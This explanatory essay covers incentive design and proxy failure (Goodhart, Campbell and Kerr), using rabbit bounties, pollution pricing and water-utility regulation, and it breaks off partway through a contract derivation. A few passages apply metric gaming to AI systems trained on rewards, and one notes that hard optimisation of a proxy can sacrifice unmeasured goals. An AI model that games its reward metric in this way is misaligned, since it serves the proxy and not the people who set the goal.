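# Steering an agent through incentives, and how rewards tied to a proxy fail

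## What does it mean to steer an agent by incentives?

An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on a measured result. One party uses it to make a desired outcome worthwhile for another party to produce. Employers pay commission on sales, and governments tax pollution by the tonne. AI developers use numerical rewards in training for a related purpose. Most of the theory comes from the economics of contracts and regulation. The method's best-known weakness is that the result one can measure and reward is seldom exactly what one wants.

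Suppose rabbits are eating the crops around a town, and the council offers residents £4 for every dead rabbit they bring to the town hall. The council is the *regulator*, the party that wants an outcome and sets the incentive (economists call it the principal). The residents are the *agents*, whose actions produce the outcome. The council's *goal* is to have fewer wild rabbits in the fields. Nobody can count those, so the council pays for something a clerk can count, the number of dead rabbits brought in, which is the *metric*. This metric is a *proxy* because it differs from the goal. A dead rabbit brought to the town hall may not mean one rabbit fewer in the fields. The bounty is the incentive, and its *strength* is the amount by which the reward rises when the metric rises by one unit, here £4 per rabbit.

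Instead of offering a bounty, the council could send its own staff out with traps, or order every household to set three traps and then inspect the gardens. Both are *direct intervention*, in which the regulator either changes the system itself or prescribes what the agent must do. The council would have to know where the rabbits are to use its own staff, or which action works to give a sensible order, and it would have to check that people carried the order out. It needs neither kind of knowledge to offer a bounty. A resident who knows of a warren behind the barn can use that knowledge, and one with a bad back can stay at home.

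Orders and incentives can both involve money, since an order usually has a fine behind it, but they differ in what the payment depends on. Under the order, the council fines a household for not setting traps, whether or not the traps would have caught anything, while under the bounty it pays for dead rabbits however the resident got them. The freedom to choose a method is valuable when the council cannot see what residents do (*hidden action*) or when residents know things about their land and costs that the council does not (*hidden information*). It also creates a problem, because a council that cannot see how residents work cannot see where the rabbits come from.

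*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), which proposes managing long-lived AI assistants somewhat as a firm manages employees, sets three conditions for a reward to work as an incentive. First, the regulator must be able to set the reward, and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding what to do. Second, the reward must depend on verified outcomes, so a bounty paid on a resident's word alone would not qualify. Third, the agent must take the reward into account in its decision, so a voucher that nobody can spend would not qualify either.

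### The agent's old goal plus the regulator's metric

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, put this kind of steering into a short formula. Their starting point is a system that can be in various states. The regulator's goal assigns a number to each state, according to how good the state is for the regulator. Because the regulator does not know enough to act on the goal directly, it acts on a metric, which also assigns a number to each state. With no agent in the picture, the regulator simply picks out the states where the metric is high. With an agent, it has the further option of using incentives to "align the agent's goals", so that the agent does the optimising while the regulator does not act at all. In the paper's notation, the result is:

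G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

G_A0 is the agent's goal before the regulator steps in, M_R is the regulator's metric, and G_AR is the agent's goal afterwards. The agent then looks for the action that maximizes G_AR. The formula has no coefficient for the strength of the incentive, but multiplying M_R by the bonus rate adds one.

The table illustrates this with invented figures for one resident over one month. The resident's old goal here is just to avoid trouble and expense, both measured in pounds.

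| What the resident does | Old goal (G_A0) | Rabbits handed in | New goal at £4 | New goal at £6 | Wild rabbits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | 0 |
| Traps wild rabbits | −£30 | 10 | £10 | £30 | 10 |
| Breeds rabbits in hutches | −£90 | 22 | −£2 | £42 | 0 |

Without a bounty, the resident stays at home. With a bounty of £4, the resident sets traps, as the council hoped, without being ordered to. At £6, the resident earns more by breeding rabbits in hutches than by trapping them, so the council pays for 22 rabbits while the fields have as many as before.

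The last column plays no part in the resident's choice. The formula contains the regulator's metric, M_R, and nowhere the regulator's goal, which one can call G_R. One can bring the goal in only by splitting the metric into two parts:

G_AR = G_A0 + G_R + (M_R − G_R)

The bracket is the gap between what the council counts and what it wants. For trapped rabbits the gap is zero, so the resident works for the council's goal as if it were the resident's own. For bred rabbits the gap is the entire metric. An agent who maximises the sum has no reason to prefer one part to the other and will increase whichever is easier. *Gaming* means raising the metric in a way that does not serve the regulator's goal.

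Even a perfect metric would not make the two parties want the same thing, because G_A0 would remain. A resident who dislikes trapping enough will stay at home whatever the clerk counts.

The new goal gives no weight to anything the metric leaves out, unless the agent already cared about it. Residents who trample the wheat while chasing rabbits still collect the full bounty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, in general-purpose AI systems, optimising a proxy that omits features that matter to the goal can sacrifice arbitrarily large amounts of those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. This is the worst case under hard optimisation, and a resident who hunts for only an hour a week will do little damage to the wheat.

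Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *Goodhart effect* for any case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. When an agent's response to the regulator's incentive causes the collapse, they call it a *cobra effect*, after a story, which they don't claim is true, about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. They distinguish this from cases in which an agent exploits the regulator's metric for purposes of its own that the regulator overlooked, without anyone having offered a reward.

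The simplest arrangement has one regulator, one agent and one metric. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like one. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, considers systems with many agents, where each agent has a goal and its own imperfect metric for that goal, so the residents may also be pursuing a proxy.

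### Changing payoffs and changing goals

The phrase "align the agent's goals" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for AI systems more than for rabbit catchers.

In economics, an incentive normally does not change the agent's preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the classical contract model, which it traces to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 work. The principal first commits to a contract, a rule that assigns a payment to each possible outcome. The agent then chooses the action that maximises its own expected utility under that contract, given that each action has a cost to the agent and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The principal foresees this response and picks the contract that serves the principal best within a budget. The agent's utility function is the same under every contract, but the payments that enter it vary, and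 the agent's best action varies with them. On this account, the resident likes money and dislikes trouble just as much after the bounty as before.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the step differently, saying that the regulator "modifies the agent goal, usually via an incentive". Their formula accordingly has one goal before the incentive and another after it. This shorthand is harmless for many purposes. If each extra pound is worth the same to the resident, and trouble simply subtracts from that value, then a resident with fixed preferences and a £4 bounty will act exactly like a resident whose goal now includes dead rabbits, valued at £4 each.

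If the council withdraws the bounty, or a nearby farm starts to offer better-paid work, a resident who wanted the money stops trapping, while one who had come to want dead rabbits carries on. A resident who was saving £100 for a bicycle stops at the twenty-fifth rabbit, which the formula does not predict. The plus sign in the formula also assumes that a reward leaves an agent's existing reasons for acting well unchanged, but it may alter them. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) discusses incentives that turned out to be counterproductive among people with such reasons.

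Training an AI system by reward is different again, because it changes the agent itself. The developer has the system attempt many tasks and scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models this for a pair of systems, a solver that does the task and an auditor that checks the solver's work. The principal chooses a set of rewards, training under those rewards changes the parameters of both systems, and the principal then judges the rewards only by how the trained systems behave. As in the contract model, the principal chooses rewards while anticipating a response. But the response here is a new set of parameters, rather than a decision by an agent whose preferences stay fixed, so the behaviour remains even if the developer switches the reward off when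 training ends. The formula would describe a system trained this way as having acquired the metric as a goal, but the model does not depend on whether that is true.

Writers on AI often use the economists' vocabulary. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's objectives to match those its makers really have, as what economists, lawyers and political scientists call a principal-agent problem. The comparison is sound about the gap between the two parties' interests, but it can mislead about the remedy, since an employer cannot rewrite an employee's preferences and an AI developer can at least try to rewrite a system's. Developers may also try incentives, as employers do. Su proposes leaving the trained system unchanged and varying what it receives in operation, such as computing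 time, memory and permissions, according to its verified record. That would be an incentive in the economist's sense if the system considers these things when deciding how to act.

### Where the worry about proxies came from

Three writers of the 1970s, working in different fields, gave the problem its usual names.

Goodhart's law began as a joke by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, about his own research. In 1970 he and a colleague found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship was reliable, interest rates would be enough to keep the money supply in check. The new system began in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome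 and at times unhappy".

Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the estimated relationship predicted. He attributes much of this growth to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which adds to measured money without financing any purchase. The relationship for a narrower measure of money held up. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

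Goodhart turned this observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In the usual wording, an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) applies this wording to uses such as automated credit scoring. Goodhart's own 1997 version omits "tend to". Neither wording refers to rewards. The law in its original form concerns any attempt to use a statistical pattern for control, and nobody paid the banks to increase broad money. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed.

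Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came closer to the case of the bounty. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's footnote. The paper contains what he calls "pessimistic laws". According to these, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

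Both appear in Campbell's example from Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged pupils for pay that depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores no longer measured what pupils knew, and lessons that might have taught them something were used to teach test answers instead. The contractors defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. His best comparison is from Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had very few. He attributes this to the fact that jobs and money had long depended on votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

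The third statement comes from *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an article that the management scholar Steven Kerr published in 1975 and later revised as Kerr (1995). Kerr starts from the premise that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Campbell was concerned with the pretending. The neglect of other activities is a separate problem that can arise even when nobody falsifies the numbers, because an agent may do plenty of A, which is rewarded, and leave B undone.

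Kerr wanted organisations to reward the behaviour they hoped for. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects to how later research on accounting and management control interpreted this advice. The chapter argues that much of this research reduced the reward system to pay plans and neglected the other ways firms influence behaviour, as though measuring the desired behaviour and paying for it were enough to get it.

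## When does an incentive do better than a direct order?

The usual argument for incentives is that the agent, like the residents in the rabbit example, knows more than the regulator. An official who orders a water company to fix 500 leaks has to guess whether 500 is too many.

The advantage of incentives over orders is easy to overstate. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares a regulator who sets a price and lets a firm choose how much to produce with one who orders a fixed quantity. A regulator who knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result either way, because for each quantity there is normally a price at which a profit-seeking firm would choose to produce it. Setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. A firm under orders also has a motive to be efficient, as long as it bears some of its own costs. Weitzman added that private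 companies almost never use internal prices to run their own divisions, although they are free to. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning.

An incentive can therefore only do better or worse than an order because of what the regulator does not know when it decides. Weitzman's order is less restrictive than an order to set three rabbit traps, since it fixes how much the firm must produce but lets the firm choose how.

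### Prices and quantities when costs are uncertain

Suppose a regulator wants a chemical plant to remove a pollutant from its waste water. The regulator estimates that the right amount is 10 tonnes a day, because the last tonne would cost the plant £20 to remove and be worth £20 to people downstream. The regulator can either order the plant to remove 10 tonnes a day or pay it £20 for each tonne it removes.

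Each further tonne is harder to remove, so the marginal cost (the cost of removing one more tonne) rises by £2 with every tonne, or C'' = 2 in Weitzman's notation. The marginal benefit falls as the water gets cleaner, by £1 with every tonne in one version of the example (B'' = −1) and by £3 in another (B'' = −3).

The true marginal cost is equally likely to be £2 higher or £2 lower than the regulator's estimate, which gives a variance, σ², of 4. The plant finds out which it is, but the regulator does not. Under the order, the plant removes 10 tonnes in either case. Under the price, it removes tonnes until the last one costs £20, so it removes 9 if costs are high and 11 if they are low.

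| Effect of using the price instead of the order | Costs turn out high | Costs turn out low |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes removed | 9 instead of 10 | 11 instead of 10 |
| Change in the plant's cost | −£21.00 | +£19.00 |
| Change in benefit if B'' = −1 | −£20.50 | +£19.50 |
| Net gain if B'' = −1 | +£0.50 | +£0.50 |
| Change in benefit if B'' = −3 | −£21.50 | +£18.50 |
| Net gain if B'' = −3 | −£0.50 | −£0.50 |

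Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the price over the order, Δ, for any such case:

Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

With the figures above, the formula gives 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = +0.5, so the price does better, and 4 × (−3 + 2) / 8 = −0.5, so the order does better.

To derive the formula, suppose marginal cost is α higher than expected. The plant then cuts its output by α/C''. If the lost output is valued at the expected price, the cut saves α²/(2C''), or £1 in the example. But the lost output was worth more than that price, because marginal benefit rises as output falls. This extra loss is −B''α²/(2C''²), which is £0.50 in one version and £1.50 in the other. Subtracting it from the saving and averaging over the possible values of α, which turns α² into σ², gives Δ. The result is exact when the marginal curves are straight, as they are here, and approximate otherwise.

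A price lets the plant do less when the work is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves money, but the people downstream get an amount nobody planned. They lose little if an extra tonne is worth about the same to them at any level, but they can lose a lot if there is a threshold, such as the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Weitzman's most extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft would be inefficient, because some could spare them more cheaply than others, but naming a price and getting too few planes would be a disaster.

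Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice between a price and an order matter more, but does not change which is better. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, because the plant responds only to its own costs and the price. It does matter when costs and benefits move together. If the work becomes expensive when people need it most, a price leads the plant to cut back at those times, which favours the order.

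The formula also shows that a price can fail badly when marginal cost is nearly flat. C'' is then close to zero, and a slightly wrong price leads producers to make far too much or far too little. Weitzman thought this gave cautious planners a reason to prefer setting quantities in many cases.

Having more producers favours prices if their cost shocks are independent. Suppose n similar plants with independent shocks share the work, and the total cost curve is the same as before. In the version where the order did better, Δ becomes 1 − 1.5/n, which is −0.5 for one plant and +0.25 for two. High costs at one plant tend to offset low costs at another, so total output varies less, and the price shifts work to whichever plant can do it at lower cost. If every plant has the same shock, because all use the same technology, Δ stays at −0.5 however many there are.

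All this assumes that the regulator can measure what it pays for. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. It is hard or impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but fairly easy to check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. A price per tonne of pollution would have to be based on a proxy, and an order to install the equipment may be better for that reason alone.

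### Paying a monopolist the whole benefit

The plant in the example gets a fixed price. A regulator can also let the payment vary with the benefit. *Decentralized method for utility regulation* (Loeb and Magat, 1979) proposes the purest version of this idea as a way to regulate monopolies.

Suppose a water company has no competitors. Households would use 12 million units a year if water were free, and 1 million fewer for every pound added to the price of a unit. The company has fixed costs of £12 million, and each unit costs a further £2 to supply. Left alone, it would charge £7 a unit, sell 5 million units and make a profit of £13 million. Its customers would gain £12.5 million in *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay.

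Under Loeb and Magat's scheme, the company sets its own price, and the regulator pays it the consumer surplus at that price. At £7 the company would now make £25.5 million. At £2 it would lose its £12 million of fixed costs on sales but receive £50 million in consumer surplus, leaving it with £38 million. This is the most it can make at any price, and £2 is also the price that maximises the total gain to the company and its customers. If each unit had cost £4, the company would have chosen £4. The regulator needs to know the demand curve to calculate the payment, but it doesn't need to know the company's costs.

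In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the company's old goal G_A0 is profit and the metric M_R is consumer surplus. Their sum is total welfare, so the company's aim matches the regulator's about as closely as an agent's can. The metric works because it adds exactly what the old goal left out. If the regulator had paid the company an amount equal to total welfare, profit would have counted twice, and the company would have charged about £5.33.

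The obvious objection is that the company keeps the entire net gain, because the public pays out the same £50 million that customers gain. This matters to any regulator who cares more about customers than about shareholders, and it matters more if taxes do damage of their own. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) reports an estimate that each dollar of tax raised costs taxpayers about 30 cents beyond the dollar itself in developed countries, and well over a dollar beyond it in poorer ones. At 30 cents per dollar, the subsidy would cause £15 million of further losses.

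Loeb and Magat proposed recovering the subsidy by either auctioning the right to be the supplier or charging the company a lump-sum tax. Neither affects the best price, because the company pays the same amount whatever price it sets. Sharkey (1979), in *Decentralized method for utility regulation: a comment*, called the pure subsidy "wholly unworkable in practice" but saw considerable merit in the combined scheme, provided the company's excess profit from it was small.

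An auction requires several capable bidders, and a tax requires the regulator to know the company's costs, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. If the regulator knew that each unit cost £2, it could tax away the whole £38 million profit. But a company whose units cost £4 makes only £20 million under the scheme, and a higher tax would drive it out of business. A regulator that cannot tell which company it is facing, and wants the water supplied either way, can therefore take at most £20 million, which leaves the low-cost company with at least £18 million.

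### Menus for companies with hidden costs

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) worked out that such a regulator should ask the company to report its cost, then use the report to set both the price and the subsidy in a way that gives the company no reason to lie. In effect, the company chooses from a menu of contracts. Armstrong and Sappington give a version with two types of company, which fits the water example.

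Suppose the regulator thinks the company's unit cost is equally likely to be £2 or £4, and cares only about customers, who also pay for any subsidy. If it knew the unit cost, it would set the price at that cost and pay the £12 million of fixed costs, leaving the company no profit. If it relied on the company to report its unit cost, a low-cost company would report £4, sell 8 million units at £2 above cost, and make £16 million. To get an honest report, the regulator must let the low-cost company make at least as much by telling the truth as by lying. Menu A below does this.

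| Contract | Price per unit | Payment to company | Profit if a unit costs £2 | Profit if a unit costs £4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A, for low cost | £2 | £28m | £16m | −£4m |
| Menu A, for high cost | £4 | £12m | £16m | £0 |
| Menu B, for low cost | £2 | £24m | £12m | −£8m |
| Menu B, for high cost | £6 | £0 | £12m | £0 |

In both menus, a low-cost company earns as much by being honest as by lying (an extra penny would make honesty more profitable), and a high-cost company would lose money by claiming to have low costs. Menu B is better for customers. It raises the price in the high-cost contract to £6, at which the company sells only 6 million units. A low-cost company that lied would then gain its £2 advantage on 6 million units instead of 8 million, so a profit of £12 million is enough to keep it honest. In general, the low-cost company's profit is the cost difference multiplied by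 the number of units sold under the high-cost contract.

The price of this saving is that customers of a high-cost company buy less water than they should. Averaged over the two possibilities, customers gain £22 million under menu B and £21 million under menu A. They would gain £29 million if the regulator knew the cost. Armstrong and Sappington's formula for the best high-cost price is:

p_H = c_H + (φ / (1 − φ)) × (1 − w) × (c_H − c_L)

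Here c_H and c_L are the two unit costs, φ is the probability that the company has low costs, and w is the weight the regulator gives to a pound of profit compared with a pound to customers. With φ = ½ and w = 0, the formula gives a price of £6. With w = 1, the price falls to £4, because a regulator that values profit and customers' money equally has no reason to distort the price. Loeb and Magat's scheme is ideal in this case.

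A company sometimes gains nothing from its private information. Suppose low unit costs come from expensive machinery, so the low-cost company has fixed costs of £30 million and the high-cost company still has fixed costs of £12 million. If the low-cost company claims to be high-cost, it gains £16 million on its sales but receives £18 million less towards its fixed costs. It has no reason to lie, and the regulator can pay each type only what it needs.

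Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, changed the assumptions about what the regulator can see. In their model, as Armstrong and Sappington present it, the regulator observes the company's unit cost but not how hard it was to reduce. The best policy now sets the price equal to the observed cost for both types. To limit the efficient company's profit, the regulator asks for less cost-cutting from the inefficient one, so the distortion moves from the price to the cost. Evans (2010) explains that, under certain conditions, a regulator can implement this policy with a menu of simple contracts, each paying a fixed fee and sharing cost over-runs in a fixed proportion. A company that expects low costs picks a large fee and bears more of any over-run, while one that expects high costs accepts a smaller fee and bears less.

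It is uncertain how far regulators behave like this. Evans notes that procurement agencies do not typically use complex contracts. Gagnepain and Ivaldi cite a 1994 study in which Frank Wolak argued that the regulator of a Californian water utility was in effect using a mechanism of Baron and Myerson's type. He inferred this from the utility's estimated costs, and it could be true even if no official had such a menu in mind.

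### Price caps and what companies cut

Many regulators cannot pay subsidies and can only limit what a company charges. The high-cost contract in menu B already does this, with a maximum price of £6 and no payment. If the regulator offered only this contract, a high-cost company would break even. A low-cost company would charge £6 and make £12 million, as it did under the menu, but its customers would gain £18 million instead of £26 million. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) identifies conditions under which a *price cap* like this is the best a regulator can do without subsidies. In some cases the best cap is so low that the least efficient companies could not operate.

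When British governments privatised utilities in the 1980s, they capped prices using a model by the economist Stephen Littlechild known as RPI − X. Prices could rise each year by no more than the rise in the retail price index minus X, the efficiency gains the regulator expected. A company that cut its costs by more than that kept the difference until the next review. Shepherd (1992) argued that in complex industries such schemes were often about as complicated as ordinary regulation and that the gains in efficiency "may often be small or nil".

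A cap rewards a company for spending less, which it can do by finding a cheaper way to provide the same service or by providing a worse one. Water regulators in England and Wales have tried to reward the first without the second. According to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), a review for the UK and Welsh governments, the economic regulator Ofwat resets its limits every five years and used to set separate allowances for capital and running costs. Companies earned a return on their capital, and observers thought this led them to build infrastructure where a cheaper operational solution would have worked. In its 2014 review, Ofwat merged the two allowances so that companies could choose the cheapest mix. It also added rewards and penalties for outcomes such as leakage, partly to stop companies saving money by cutting service or harming the environment.

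Under the merged allowance, a company can now put off replacing old pipes, count the unspent money as an efficiency saving, and use it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. The Independent Water Commission calls this a risk, but doesn't estimate how much money companies diverted this way. It wants Ofwat's successor to ring-fence the money for maintenance. The commission also found that Ofwat's growing list of performance incentives had made returns uncertain and may have held companies back, so it recommended fewer of them.

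Oxera's *A new approach to performance and supervision* (2025), a consultancy report, finds that between the 1994 and 2024 reviews, the value of the capital on which companies earn a return rose by about 230%, while allowances for maintaining it rose by about 60%. This suggests that maintenance fell behind. However, allowances are what the regulator permitted, not what companies spent, and the capital's book value is a rough guide to how many pipes need maintenance.

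In November 2026 the House of Commons EFRA Committee found the water industry struggling with sewage overflows, pollution incidents and interruptions to supply, but said that drinking water works relatively well (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). We can't attribute this record to price caps alone, because the same companies are also under direct orders through their discharge permits. The companies take many of the samples that show whether they comply, which is a weakness whether the regulator uses incentives or direct orders.

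### When good results bring harder targets

At each review the regulator sets new limits based on what companies have spent. A company that has shown it can manage on less can expect a tighter limit next time, so it has a reason not to show it. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Suppose the water company with two possible costs deals with the regulator over two periods and values a pound in the second at 50p in the first. If the regulator could commit to menu B for both periods, a low-cost company would make £12 million in each, worth £18 million in all. But once the company has revealed that its units cost £2, the regulator will want to set a price of £2 and pay only the fixed costs, leaving no profit. If the company had passed for high-cost, the regulator would have set a price of £4, and the company would have made £16 million in the second period. To get an honest answer, the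 regulator has to compensate the company in advance for that lost profit. The low-cost company now gets £12 million plus half of £16 million, or £20 million, so it gains at its customers' expense from the regulator's inability to commit.

The first-period payment to a low-cost company is then £32 million. A high-cost company could pose as a low-cost one, take this payment and shut down before the second period. The payment would just cover its fixed costs and the £20 million it lost on sales. If companies cared any more about the future, the payment would have to be larger, and posing would become profitable. Armstrong and Sappington show that the regulator must then distort prices further. When the future matters enough, the regulator does better to let the two types sometimes behave alike, and so to learn less about them.

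They conclude that customers and companies can both gain when a regulator is slow to notice that costs have fallen. Setting a fixed period between reviews is a crude way to create that delay. Under a simple five-year cap, a company keeps a first-year saving for five years but a last-year saving for only one, so near the end of the period it has a reason to put off cutting costs until after the review.

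Another remedy is to set each company's target from other companies' costs, so that its own savings do little to tighten its target. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows that, when companies' costs are correlated, long-term contracts based on such comparisons can work even if the regulator cannot promise not to renegotiate them. Ofwat relies heavily on such comparisons, but they offer little protection if most companies underspend on maintenance at once. Ofwat's models start from past spending, and the Independent Water Commission points out that if companies spent too little on maintenance in the past, the models could carry the shortfall into successive allowances.

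The commission also found that Ofwat rewarded business plans whose costs came close to its own view, which gave companies a reason to hide any gap between what they asked for and what they needed. In Baron and Myerson's scheme, by contrast, the regulator pays the company to reveal what it knows.

The commission proposed relying less on formulas and more on supervision by teams of engineers and financial experts who know each company well. This would reduce the regulator's ignorance about companies, which is the main reason for using incentives. But in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the committee warns that officials who work closely with a company may come to serve its interests, or hope to work for it later.

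Agents can also evade direct orders. An Ofwat rule prohibits certain performance-related pay for water executives, but a company may be able to pay them in a way that falls outside the rule. In November 2026, Ofwat's *Call for evidence* (2026) asked how to reduce the risk of companies undermining the rule. On the same day, *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* (2026), a statement from Defra, the environment ministry, warned against loopholes.

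## How strong should a reward be when it is tied to a proxy?

A regulator that faces no hidden information may still be unable to observe the agent's actions, a problem that economists call *moral hazard*. It then has to rely on a reward instead of supervision, and decide how strong to make that reward. The best reward is weaker when the metric differs from the goal. It is also weaker when luck affects the results, even if the metric matches the goal.

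### Paying for the goal itself

Suppose the council from the rabbit example hires one resident as its rabbit catcher and can measure exactly what it wants, the value of the crops saved from rabbits. It still cannot see how hard the catcher works, and that value also depends on foxes, disease and the weather, so a poor result may just be bad luck.

Gibbons (2001) sets out the standard model in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. The catcher chooses an effort level, a. The value of the crops saved is y = a + ε, where ε is luck, with mean zero and variance σ². The council pays a wage w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate, the catcher's share of each extra pound. Effort costs the catcher c(a), and each further unit costs more than the last.

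The contract has to meet two constraints, which Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), puts at the centre of the problem. The agent must expect to do at least as well under the contract as elsewhere, or they will refuse it. The agent must also prefer the intended effort to any other, because nobody can enforce it. The council can meet the first constraint by adjusting the salary, but it can meet the second only through the bonus rate. A catcher on a bonus rate of b increases effort until the cost of one more unit, c'(a), equals b.

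A higher bonus rate brings more effort, but it also exposes the catcher to more luck. A catcher who dislikes risk will want compensation for this, and in the model the compensation comes to ½rb²σ², where r measures the dislike of risk. The surplus, the total gain that the two parties have to share, is therefore:

Surplus = a − c(a) − ½rb²σ²

The salary drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Raising b by a small amount raises effort by 1/c'' times that amount, where c'' is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 − b to the surplus, since it is worth 1 and costs b. The best bonus rate is the one at which this gain, (1 − b)/c'', just equals the extra cost of risk, rbσ². Solving for b gives:

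b* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c'')

The rate should be lower if the catcher minds risk more, if luck matters more, or if effort responds less to money.

For example, if everything is measured in hundreds of pounds, c(a) = a²/2, so that c'' = 1, and rσ² = 1, the formula gives a rate of one half. The catcher then saves £50 of crops at a cost of £12.50 in effort and £12.50 in risk, which leaves £25. At a rate of 1, the catcher would save £100 of crops, but effort and risk would each cost £50, leaving nothing. If the council could see the catcher working, it would pay a fixed wage for the work needed to save the full £100 of crops and gain £50 after covering the cost of effort.

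If the catcher does not mind risk, r is zero and b* = 1. The catcher keeps every extra pound, and so gains by doing all the work that is worth more than it costs. The council gets its share through a negative salary. In the example, the catcher would pay up to £50 for the job, much as a tenant farmer pays rent. Loeb and Magat's scheme for monopolists has the same structure, with an auction or a tax in place of the rent. Such a contract requires an agent who can afford to pay in a bad year. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007) describe it as fully optimal for a risk-neutral agent who "is not wealth constrained".

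Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, found little support in earlier empirical work for the prediction that riskier work should carry weaker incentives. Szalay and Yokeeswaran (2014) offer a possible explanation. In their model, managers choose how volatile their firm's profits will be, and under some conditions volatile profits and strong incentives occur together. This can happen when managers who don't mind risk accept stronger incentives and also pick riskier projects. If so, comparing firms is a poor test of whether the formula is right for any one manager.

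### Which measurements belong in the contract

The council may have other numbers it could use, such as the crop losses in the next parish. In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell each published a rule for deciding whether to use them, now called the *informativeness principle*. An additional measurement is valuable if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing metric doesn't.

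Losses in the next parish don't directly measure the catcher's effort, but the council can use them to judge how much of the catcher's result was luck. If losses were low everywhere, a good result is less impressive. The council can therefore improve the contract by paying for results relative to the neighbours'. The same logic applies to comparing water companies' costs.

Holmström illustrates the other half of the principle with burglary insurance. Suppose careful householders have fewer break-ins, but their care does not affect how much is stolen in a break-in. The size of the loss then adds no evidence of carelessness beyond the break-in itself. The best policy therefore charges the householder a fixed sum for any break-in and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

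The principle follows from the shape of the best contract when the agent can choose between high and low effort. Let H and L be the probabilities of a given result under high and low effort. The wage w for that result should satisfy:

1/u'(w) = λ + μ(1 − L/H)

Here u'(w) is the value to the agent of one more pound, and λ and μ are positive numbers set by the two constraints. If a result is equally likely under high and low effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets a standard wage. The agent gets more than that for results that are more likely under high effort, and less for results that are more likely under low effort. A new measurement can affect the wage only by changing the ratio L/H. Even a noisy measurement can do this, since its effect on pay can be small.

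The regulator knows that the agent will choose high effort, because it designed the contract to have that effect. It therefore has nothing to detect, even though the contract looks meant for detection.

All this assumes that the agent has only one task. Holmström points out that filtering the oil price out of an oil executive's pay removes luck, but also removes a reason to adjust the company's investment when the price changes.

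### When the metric is not the goal

Gibbons admits that the classic model "cannot even express Kerr's title", about rewarding A while hoping for B, because it uses one number for both what the regulator measures and what the regulator wants. Economists separated the two quantities in the early 1990s, and Gibbons gives a simple version with two tasks and an agent who doesn't mind risk.

Let the efforts on the two tasks be a1 and a2. They affect the goal, y, and the metric, p, in different proportions:

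y = f1a1 + f2a2

p = g1a1 + g2a2

Luck may affect both, but it averages zero and can be left out. The agent's cost of effort is (a1² + a2²)/2, and the wage is s + bp. The agent chooses the efforts that maximise b(g1a1 + g2a2) minus this cost, which are a1 = bg1 and a2 = bg2. How hard the agent works on a task depends only on what it does for the metric. Putting these efforts into the surplus, y minus the cost of effort, gives:

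Surplus = b(f1g1 + f2g2) − ½b²(g1² + g2²)

The benefit rises in proportion to b and the cost rises with its square, so there is a best rate:

b* = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

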